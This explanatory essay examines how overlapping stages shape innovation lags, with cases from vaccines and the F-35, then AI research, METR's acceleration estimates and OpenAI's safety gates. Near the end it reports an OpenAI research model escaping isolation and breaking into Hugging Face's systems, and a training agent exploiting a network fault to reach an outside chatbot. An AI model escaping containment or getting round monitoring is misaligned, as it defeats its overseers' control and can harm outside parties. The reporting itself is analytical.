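Offsets avoid the double counting that inflated the sum of durations for aneurysm screening. But they depend on the conditions under which people started the next stage, and those conditions can change. In one comparison that Hanney and colleagues cite, HIV drugs had the shortest Phase III trials because American regulators let companies apply for approval of almost all AIDS drugs before completing large-scale human trials.

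## How long does a process take when its stages overlap?

Besides collecting innovation lags, Enos worked out what pattern they should follow if an innovation were a series of steps. Someone has to pick an invention, raise money, set up an organization, find a plant, hire workers and open a market. Enos assumed that there are a great many steps and that each starts when the one before it ends. He treated the times they take as random, independent of one another, and following the same probability distribution. The innovation lag is then the sum of these times.

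When a lag is the sum of many independent, random step times, quick and slow steps tend to cancel out. The distribution of total lags then approaches the normal distribution, or bell curve, even if the times for single steps follow a very different distribution. Most lags should therefore fall fairly close to the average, with about as many far above it as far below.

### Why the lags don't form a bell curve

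The lags of Enos's 35 products don't fit a bell curve. Their mean is 13.6 years, and he gives their standard deviation, a measure of spread, as 16.3 years. A bell curve with those figures would put about a fifth of the lags, or seven of the 35, below zero, which would mean that those products went on sale before anyone invented them. Enos called the figures "an unlikely pair of statistics" for a sample from a normal distribution. Leaving out the fluorescent lamp, his longest case, still puts about a sixth of the curve below zero.

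Enos thought his sample of nine refining processes was too small to give a confident answer. He concluded only that, whatever the reasons for the wide variation, he couldn't compare the two groups with methods designed for normally distributed data.

The steps of an innovation may come in strict sequence even if the lags don't form a bell curve, because a sequence produces a bell curve only if Enos's other assumptions also hold. He assumed a great many steps, and perhaps only a few of them take much time. Suppose that three steps always take a year each, while the fourth, finding a buyer, takes one year for nine products in ten and forty years for the tenth. The steps follow one another, yet the lag is four years for most products and 43 for the rest.

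The steps may also affect one another. A war or a shortage of money can slow all of them at once, and then quick steps no longer offset slow ones. Among the household products that Kohli and colleagues studied, those with longer incubations tended to take longer to reach peak sales. Enos admitted that combining different industries in one sample might distort the pattern. Mechanical innovations seemed to take the least time and electronic ones the most, and a mixture of bell curves can be lopsided even if each curve is symmetrical.

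Even if the lags had followed a bell curve, the stages might still have overlapped. When stages overlap, the time from the start of the first stage to the start of the last is the sum of the offsets between successive starts. A sum of many independent offsets approaches a bell curve, just as a sum of many independent durations does. The shape of the distribution of lags is therefore very weak evidence of whether the stages overlapped.

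### Adding offsets instead of durations

The method that gave the right total for the microwave oven works for any number of overlapping stages. The total time is the sum of the offsets plus the duration of the last stage, if no earlier stage finishes after the last one.

An imaginary technology needs six years of research, five of engineering, four of scale-up and ten of adoption. If each stage starts only when the previous one ends, the process takes 25 years. If engineering starts three years after research starts, scale-up two years after engineering starts, and adoption two years after scale-up starts, the process takes 3 + 2 + 2 + 10, or 17 years.

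| Stage | Duration in years | Years in strict sequence | Years with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Engineering | 5 | 6 to 11 | 3 to 8 |
| Scale-up | 4 | 11 to 15 | 5 to 9 |
| Adoption | 10 | 15 to 25 | 7 to 17 |

Each stage in the last column takes as long as before, and the eight years saved come entirely from starting stages sooner.

The sum of 17 years doesn't include the durations of the first three stages. If research took twelve years instead of six, but engineers could still start after three, adoption would still finish in year 17. A forecaster therefore can't work out the total just from how long research usually takes, and may not need to know that if they know the offsets.

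The same rule covers idle time. If engineering starts a year after the six years of research end, the offset is seven years.

The proviso matters only when measuring the time until all the work ends, because that total runs until the last stage finishes. Research that continues after adoption doesn't change the date of wide use.

For decades, project planners have calculated schedules by adding the times of tasks that run in series and counting only the longest of any tasks that run in parallel. Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, describe this method and illustrate it with the design of a camera. Once the specifications and the basic concept are ready, one group can design the lens and its housing while another works on the body, shutter, viewfinder and film mechanism. The design is finished when the slower group finishes. The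 method fails within the second group's work because those four parts all depend on one another, so no order of work gives everyone the information they need before they start.

### What holds up the next stage

Before using the same three-year offset for another technology, a forecaster has to know what kept the engineers from starting on the first day.

Sometimes a stage cannot start until an earlier one delivers a required result, such as a drug's regulatory approval or a building in which to install equipment. The offset between the starts of the two stages is then at least as long as it takes to deliver that result. Spending more money or accepting more risk does not remove the requirement.

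More often the next stage needs information, and people can guess what they don't yet know. Engineers who make the tools for stamping car doors need to know the door's shape, but they can order steel and plan the tools from a sketch. *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) follows ten such decisions at a German car manufacturer, where one of the researchers spent four months watching engineers design a climate control system. A manager there compared the work to building a house. The kitchen has to be planned before the walls are up, but a planner who starts from the architect's first drawings will probably have to plan it twice.

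A stage that needs no result from the one before it can also be delayed by a shared resource. If a firm's only team of engineers is busy, a second project has to wait. This looks like a gate in the dated record, since one job starts when the other ends. But the firm can remove this delay by hiring another team, which wouldn't help if the project were waiting for an approval.

When the missing item is information, starting early is risky, and the degree of risk varies. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that preliminary information can be imprecise or unstable. An estimate that a car will weigh around 3,000 pounds is imprecise, though it may never change. A figure given to the last pound is unstable if the designers may replace it next week. The people who receive the figure can pick the most likely value and correct their work later, or they can prepare for several possible values at once.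 Terwiesch and colleagues recommend picking one value when waiting would do a lot of harm and corrections are easy. Preparing for several makes more sense when the engineers know the possible values and can easily keep them open.

Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, warn that careless overlap can increase effort and cost and make the product worse, so they reject the common advice to overlap as much as possible. In their model, the decision depends on how quickly the earlier stage settles on its final answer (evolution) and how much later work a change in that answer would spoil (sensitivity). Overlap is safest when the answer settles early and changes would spoil little work. If the answer settles late but changes would spoil little, the later team can start from a provisional answer and revise. If changes would spoil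 a lot but the answer is nearly settled, the earlier team can finalize it ahead of time and make no further changes. When the answer settles late and changes would spoil a lot, the earlier team may be able to split the information and pass on only the parts that are already firm. Krishnan and his co-authors applied the model to electronic pagers and car doors.

These studies cover product development, where stages last months and the companies had usually made something similar before. Research on a new technology is harder to overlap with later work because nobody knows how far the current answer is from the final one. An engineer who has designed five car doors can judge which dimensions will change, but nobody had such experience with the first laser.

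### When early work has to be done again

The total is 17 years only if every early start succeeds. Suppose instead that early use of the technology exposes a fault with probability p, and that repairing it takes three years. After each repair, use exposes another fault with probability p. A project therefore needs at least one repair with probability p, at least two with probability p × p, and so on. The expected number of repairs is the sum of these probabilities, p/(1 − p), so the expected delay is 3p/(1 − p) years.

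If p is 0.4, the expected delay is two years and the overlapping process takes 19 years on average, six fewer than strict sequence. If p is 0.8, the expected delay is twelve years and the average total is 29, which is slower than strict sequence if waiting would have avoided the faults. The two approaches take the same time on average when p is about 0.73.

Projects vary widely around the average. With p at 0.8, a fifth of projects need no repair and finish in 17 years, and almost half finish in under 25. But about one in nine needs ten repairs or more and takes at least 47 years. So overlap can be slower on average and still be quicker in almost half of projects. Rework also produces a long tail of very slow projects, much like the tail in Enos's data.

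The hardest thing to find out is often whether waiting would have avoided the faults. If more research would have revealed them, starting early saves a few years of waiting but adds years of repair. But some faults appear only when people use the technology, so they would also delay the 25-year sequence. At a p of 0.8, that sequence would take 37 years on average, eight more than the overlapping process. People who start early at least find such faults sooner.

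The example also assumes that adoption stops completely during each repair. If people keep using the faulty version while engineers fix it, the delay to adoption is less than three years, and perhaps zero.

Engineers have built more detailed models on the same principle. Smith and Eppinger (1997), in *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design*, give each task a fixed duration and a probability that its result will force people to repeat another task. They calculate the project's expected duration and look for the order of tasks that makes it shortest. The order matters because if an early task often has to change, the work that depends on it may have to be redone.

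In their 1995 paper, Smith and Eppinger model a team that works on all the connected tasks at once, in rounds. Each round creates a predictable amount of rework for the next. For the camera, they assume, for example, that a complete redesign of the shutter would require the team to redo 30 percent of the work on the viewfinder. Each round is smaller than the one before it, but by the end the team has done 2.8 times the original work on the shutter, 3.8 times on the viewfinder, 3.6 times on the body and 2.4 times on the film mechanism.

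Suppose that each of the four tasks takes ten weeks the first time, and that every round lasts as long as its longest task. A planner who ignored rework would expect the team to finish in ten weeks, because the tasks run in parallel. On Smith and Eppinger's figures, the work takes about 38 weeks, almost as long as doing the four tasks one after another without rework. The team couldn't really avoid rework by doing the tasks in sequence, since whoever went first would have to guess what the others were going to do. But the calculation does suggest that rework may use up most of the time that parallel work seems to save.

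The total work depends sharply on how strongly the tasks affect one another. In the simplest case, where each round creates a fixed fraction x of the previous round's work, the total is 1/(1 − x) times the first round. That is twice the first round when x is 0.5 and ten times when x is 0.9. If x is one or more, the work never ends, which Smith and Eppinger interpret as a design with no feasible solution or a team whose members refuse to compromise.

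They invented the fractions for the camera. They also applied the method to brake design at General Motors, using engineers' judgments of whether each dependence was strong, medium or weak. The brake system had more than 100 design parameters, 28 of which formed a connected block. Before the study, the engineers thought that noise, pulsation and worn linings controlled how often they had to redo the work. In the model, the group of parameters that took the most rework was the one that determines how quickly the car stops. This suggests that even experienced people can misjudge which part of a process is holding it up, but it doesn't prove the engineers wrong, because the strengths are rough estimates and the authors had no data on task times.

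Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier research in which rework consumed up to half of a company's engineering capacity and up to a third of its development budget. Typical projects may lose much less.

### What faster research saves

If research became ten times faster and everything else stayed the same, the six years of research in the example would shrink to 0.6. If the stages ran in strict sequence, the total would fall by 5.4 years, from 25 to 19.6.

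Faster research shortens the overlapping process less. If engineers still start halfway through the research, they start after 0.3 years instead of three, so the total falls by 2.7 years, from 17 to 14.3. The time saved in the second half of the research doesn't affect the completion date, because the engineers weren't waiting for that half.

The 2.7-year figure depends on what caused the offset. If a gate required complete research results before engineering could begin, the whole 5.4 years would count, even if all the later stages overlapped. If the engineers started in year three because they were busy with something else until then, faster research would save no time. A forecaster can't tell from the durations alone whether the right figure is 5.4 years, 2.7 years or zero.

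Rework makes faster research more valuable again, as long as repairs also involve research. Suppose one of the three years in each repair is research. Working ten times faster then cuts each repair to 2.1 years. If p is 0.4, the expected delay falls from 2 years to 1.4, a further saving of 0.6 years. If p is 0.8, it falls from 12 years to 8.4. Together with the shorter offset, that saves 6.3 years, more than the same speed-up saves in strict sequence without faults, because people return to research many times in a process with many loops and save time on each return.

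Better research could also lower p, for example by finding faults before the technology reaches its users, and hasty research could raise it. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6 would reduce the expected delay from 12 years to 4.5, even if research went no faster.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The trial stages of the COVID-19 vaccine developed by the American company Moderna overlapped, and their dates are unusually well documented. The first Phase I volunteer received a dose on March 16, 2020. Phase II started on May 29 and Phase III on July 27, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine for emergency use on December 18. Phase II started 74 days after Phase I, Phase III started 59 days after that, and authorization followed 144 days later, for a total of 277 days, or about nine months.

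The trials themselves lasted much longer. Researchers planned to follow the volunteers in Phase I and Phase II for a year after their second dose, which came four weeks after the first. Phase I alone therefore took longer than the whole path to authorization. If Moderna had completed each trial before starting the next, Phase III could not have begun before about May 2022. This comparison overstates the time saved relative to ordinary practice, since companies don't usually wait for the last follow-up visit before planning the next trial. They do normally stop to analyze results, raise money and seek permission, but in 2020 those pauses nearly disappeared.

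To start Phase III, the company needed to know which dose to use and whether the vaccine had caused serious harm in the first weeks. Early results from Phase I were enough to answer both questions. Phase III didn't have to wait for the year-long follow-up, which was for questions such as how long antibodies last.

Manufacturing started early too. In April 2020 the US government promised Moderna up to $483 million for development and for expanding production. In August it ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, four months before anyone outside a trial could receive one. If the vaccine had failed, most of that production would have been worthless.

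However, the FDA still wanted at least half of the Phase III volunteers to have been followed for two months after their last dose before it authorized the vaccine. The trial also had to show that the vaccine prevented disease, which meant waiting for enough volunteers to fall ill. By mid-November, 95 of about 30,000 had, and only five of those had received the vaccine. The surge in infections that autumn shortened this wait, and a larger trial would have too, but faster laboratory work would not have.

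Other developers overlapped the same stages, but their vaccines were delayed or abandoned. In July 2020, the US government promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion to develop a vaccine and supply 100 million doses. In December, the two companies announced that the vaccine had produced too weak an immune response in older people because the doses contained too little of the active ingredient. They had to reformulate it and run a new Phase II trial, and European regulators did not approve it until November 2022. The Australian government had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine before researchers abandoned it in December 2020 because it could cause false positives on HIV tests.

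These failures cost a lot of money but did not delay other vaccines much. Governments had paid for several candidates at once, so a fault in one delayed only that one. This is a large part of why the strategy worked. A country that had overlapped the stages for a single candidate could easily have finished later than one that ran them one after another.

The whole innovation lag was also longer than the nine months. Researchers had been working on messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, for decades. They had learned how to stabilize a coronavirus's spike protein from work on MERS, a related disease. Most of the "research" stage was therefore over before COVID-19 appeared.

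### The F-35

The program to build the F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin, went much worse. The Department of Defense started it in October 2001 and planned for development, testing and production to overlap heavily, with full-rate production in 2012. In *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized the plan to start production before tests had demonstrated acceptable performance. GAO reported that the department intended to build 424 aircraft in the initial phase of production for more than $49 billion.

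By 2009 the department had a plan to buy even faster. The table uses GAO's figures from that year, most of which were projections.

| Year | Total aircraft bought | Total cost in billions of dollars | Flight tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30 | 7.4 | 2% |
| 2011 | 132 | 28.2 | 34% |
| 2012 | 241 | 42.5 | 62% |
| 2013 | 360 | 57.0 | 88% |
| 2014 | 506 | 72.3 | 100% |

Testing fell far behind. GAO said that about two-thirds of development testing remained in June 2013, and it expected more design changes. It put the cost of rework to fix problems found in testing at $1.7 billion over ten years of production. The department still planned to buy 289 aircraft, for $57.8 billion, before flight testing ended.

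A later Pentagon estimate for retrofitting the early aircraft came to much the same amount. Drew reported in the aviation magazine Flightglobal that it was $1.69 billion, with $1.19 billion for known faults and $500 million for faults that officials expected to discover. The officials were in effect treating p as close to 1. The next year's estimate was $1.76 billion, according to Inside Defense, although the figure had fallen by nearly $1 billion between 2012 and 2014.

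With aircraft, the cost of a fault also depends on how many have been built when someone finds it. If a repair costs $5 million per aircraft, finding the fault after 30 aircraft costs $150 million, and finding it after 300 costs $1.5 billion. Starting production earlier, or testing more slowly, raises the cost of every fault that testing reveals.

Even so, the estimated cost of the retrofits equals only about one percent of the increase in the program's total cost. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017), the program's estimated cost rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012, although the department had cut the number of aircraft from 2,866 to 2,457. The cost per aircraft doubled, from $81 million to $161 million.

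GAO nevertheless says overlap was a major cause of the higher costs and delays, along with the department's poor knowledge of the critical technologies and the design at the start. This could be right, partly because a retrofit estimate leaves out the disruption that faults cause elsewhere. The department regularly had to divert resources from developing and testing new software to fix unexpected problems in older versions, and GAO found that these problems compounded over time. Because the versions shared resources, rework on one delayed the next.

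GAO does not separate the delay caused by overlap from the delay caused by immature technology, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A strictly sequential program that started with the same gaps in knowledge would probably have been late as well. Under the models of Krishnan and his co-authors, those gaps would have been a reason against overlap, because the design was far from settled and changes to finished aircraft were expensive.

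The department responded by increasing the offset. Between 2001 and 2007 it postponed the purchase of 931 aircraft, and by 2012 it had postponed another 450. According to GAO's 2013 *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, the program was still paying for substantial rework that year, but each new aircraft needed less of it.

The F-35 did not enter full-rate production until its original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The estimated cost had reached $485 billion by the end of 2023, though program officials attribute much of the latest increase to a modernization effort that was not part of the original plan.

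Overlap did get aircraft to users before development was complete. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for operations in July 2015 and the Air Force followed in August 2016, both with limited combat capabilities. If the department had built nothing for them until March 2024, and development had still taken as long, the Marines would have waited almost nine years more. Whether the overlap was worthwhile depends on how useful the limited aircraft were and how much sooner development would have ended without having to repair them.

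Vaccine makers could throw away a bad batch, and the check before authorization kept bad batches out of use. The Department of Defense, by contrast, could hardly scrap hundreds of faulty fighters, so it had to repair them while it kept buying more. GAO warned in 2022 that the department would own about a third of its planned aircraft before it reached the full-rate milestone, and that fixing them later would cost more than resolving the problems before production.

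In its 2025 report, GAO found that leading companies repeatedly cycle through design, validation and production to deliver products quickly. It encouraged the F-35 program to do more of this, rather than return to a strict sequence, by using digital models that developers can test in simulation. If developers find a fault in a digital model, they can correct the design without having to retrofit a fleet.

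## Do research, engineering and use come in sequence in AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades". They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology, so they don't expect its effects to be small. Their prediction depends largely on dividing AI's progress into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go.

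### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's scheme has four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of it. Innovation is the development of products that apply a method, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social change that goes with adoption, as firms reorganize their work and governments change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor use "innovation" for building a product, whereas Fagerberg and the OECD use it for bringing the product into use.

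The knowledge available for models to learn from limits invention. Much of what a firm knows is a trade secret or was never written down, and new knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies have good reason to keep slow. Innovation is delayed because a model that does well on a test may still be too unreliable to build a product on. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly measures knowledge of the law and is a poor measure of the work of a practicing lawyer. Adoption is slow at first because cautious buyers wait for a track record, which grows slowly while there are few users. Diffusion then depends on how fast organizations can change.

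Narayanan and Kapoor's stages resemble those of the linear model, but they hold that the earlier stages can advance only through feedback from the later ones. Their main example is the self-driving car. Better software allowed the cars to drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers better data, which they used to improve the software. The process took more than two decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a blog essay that both men reviewed in draft, contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after about three hours of training. Both improved through repeated feedback, but each round for the cars included field trials. Some faults appeared only in the field. For example, Waymo's self-driving cars once kept honking at one another in the middle of the night in a crowded lot where they waited between rides.

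Testing before release doesn't always find such faults. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

This is close to the chain-linked model, in which users' experience goes back into the next design. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many improvements to wait until people have used the previous version, which would limit the speed of progress. If a technology needs six rounds of improvement and each round takes three years of use, the process will take 18 years, even if researchers need no time between rounds. If each round takes a month, it will take half a year. The scheme's prediction therefore depends heavily on how long a round takes, which the list of stages doesn't include.

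*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restated the thesis that AI is a normal technology. It described a "long causal chain" between improvements in AI's capabilities and its effects on society, and said that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. It said this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, since many of the limits lie outside the systems. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion further into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and a later period of adaptation.

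None of this requires one stage to end before the next begins. Even if every improvement must be deployed before it affects anyone, researchers can work on the next one in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that methods, applications and adoption happen on different timescales, which doesn't imply that they happen in sequence.

### Five, ten or 36 years

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models familiar to the public. A forecaster measuring how long AI took to reach that point could count from any of three well-known papers.

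In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how a neural network, a web of simple connected units, could learn by backpropagation. The method calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In 2012 AlexNet, a large network trained on graphics chips, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer (the "T" in ChatGPT), a network design in which a model calculates how relevant each word in a passage is to the others.

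| Start of the lag | Years to ChatGPT | What counts as the invention | An earlier practical use | Years to that use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | 36 | The learning method | Reading bank checks, 1996 | 10 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 10 | Proof that large networks work, given enough data and computing power | Google's photo search, 2013 | 1 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 5 | The design of the model behind ChatGPT | Google's web search, 2019 | 2 |

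The 36-year lag includes a long wait for computers fast enough, and datasets large enough, to make big networks worthwhile. Faster research on backpropagation would not have removed most of that wait. Starting the count in 1986 also credits people who were not trying to build a chatbot, much as Enos credited Hertz with the wireless telegraph. The five-year lag treats everything before 2017 as knowledge that was already available, but even the transformer's designers were mainly working on machine translation. The ten-year lag is the right choice only if the uncertain part was whether large networks would work at all.

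The end date is just as open to dispute. If an innovation is the first practical use of an invention, ChatGPT came too late to be the innovation for any of the three. Its release is better understood as the start of mass adoption. Measuring to an earlier practical use shortens the lags to between one and ten years.

The stages also overlapped for most of this period. Banks were using networks trained by backpropagation 16 years before AlexNet, while researchers still disagreed about whether such networks had much of a future. Diffusion was far from complete when ChatGPT appeared. The Deep View, a newsletter, notes that transformers are nearly a decade old, yet Narayanan and Kapoor found that people still predict criminal and insurance risks with decades-old statistical techniques.

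### Use before release, and training after it

AI companies now put models to work before they release them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment among the company's staff, and external deployment to the public. Useful work begins in the research phase, although the division looks like a sequence from research to use. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI had 10,000 agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) work together in this phase to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

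During internal deployment, OpenAI employees use the model for their ordinary work. It can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI observes how the model behaves and considers this when deciding whether to release it. Employees are therefore using the model while its developers are still testing it, so a historian could put this period in either stage.

Earlier use shapes later models too. Before OpenAI lets a model out of isolation, it replays records of past work with Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers had typed into earlier versions.

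Developers usually follow a model's main training run with post-training, which adjusts the model's behavior and can add skills. They can also do more post-training after release, when people are already using the model.

Money also flows back from use to research. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue gives AI companies more to spend on the computing power they need to train the next models. This feedback is less direct than a bug report, but the spread of today's products still partly determines how soon better ones appear.

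Research, engineering and use overlap most directly when AI models help develop their successors. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that AI agents can perform some research tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Lehane distinguishes this from fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop one generation after another by themselves, and says that the latter was not happening in September 2026.

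### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, investigated how much this speeds up AI research and development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

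METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, scores on this scale have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

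The result depends on which models and methods the analyst chooses. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its competitors.

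The acceleration is also much clearer in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. A lag measured between public releases can therefore miss progress that Anthropic's researchers are already using.

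METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

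Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The stated aim was to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

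However, Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

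If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

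Better algorithms in turn require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, and computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at a rough figure of ten.

Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is interesting but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much faster they have become. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and objected to its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

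If the estimate is even roughly right, progress only doubles when researchers work ten times faster, because they still have to wait for experiments. Similarly, a participant in a discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa, also of METR, pointed out that if coding had taken half of the researchers' time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double their output.

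METR's findings are good evidence that use feeds back into invention at one company, since Anthropic's staff use existing models to make better ones. But METR published no separate figures for the stages of model training, so outsiders can't tell which steps got shorter. The test scores also don't show how quickly products or wide use will follow.

### What holds a model back

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model outside isolation, OpenAI relies more on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, and on filters that block dangerous requests. Outside testers also examine its most capable models before public release. OpenAI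 says it may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

A model has to pass these reviews before release, but they don't necessarily delay AI research as a whole. Suppose a company takes six months to train each model and two months to review it. If it trains the next model during each review, the tenth reaches the public after 62 months. If it waits for each review to finish before it starts training again, the tenth takes 80 months. In the first case only the last review adds to the total, because the others overlap with training.

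Some gates do stop training, though. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model whose abilities reach the "High" threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model in the Critical category for the first time, because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

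By then OpenAI had already interrupted its research. In July, one of its research models had escaped isolation during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

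On September 20, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added further barriers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during that pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). This requirement would put a checkpoint inside the research stage, where the linear model has no boundary.

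These two completed pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. They are much shorter than the years of testing some drugs must go through, and AI companies mostly impose them on themselves. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, although a board committee oversees the decisions. The company could also rewrite its rules, and was doing so in August. Rules like these are common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to test models during training, before deployment and after it, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the right protections exist.

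A government can also impose a gate after people have started using a model. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. Customers who lost access went from using the models back to waiting for permission.

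### How many people use AI, and how much

A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss illustrates the difference between adoption and diffusion. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. But most of them used it infrequently, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The corresponding gain in labor productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

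By the first measure, generative AI spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20 percent of Americans within three years of its first mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for little or nothing, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each. They say generative AI might have spread much more slowly if we measured adoption by use.

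AI use among firms started from a lower level. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in fall 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. The survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or the whole company has reorganized around it.

Revenue growth suggests that use has grown a great deal since the 2024 survey. Todd estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Revenue is a rough measure of use, because it also depends on prices and on how much each customer buys. It can rise quickly if a few software companies run agents all day, even if most firms barely change how they work.

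So adoption and diffusion overlap. Some firms are reorganizing their work around AI while others have not tried it yet, and a firm may adopt a newer model before it finishes adjusting to the last one. The survey figures of 40 percent of adults and at most 3.5 percent of working hours are for the same month.

### Which boundaries are real

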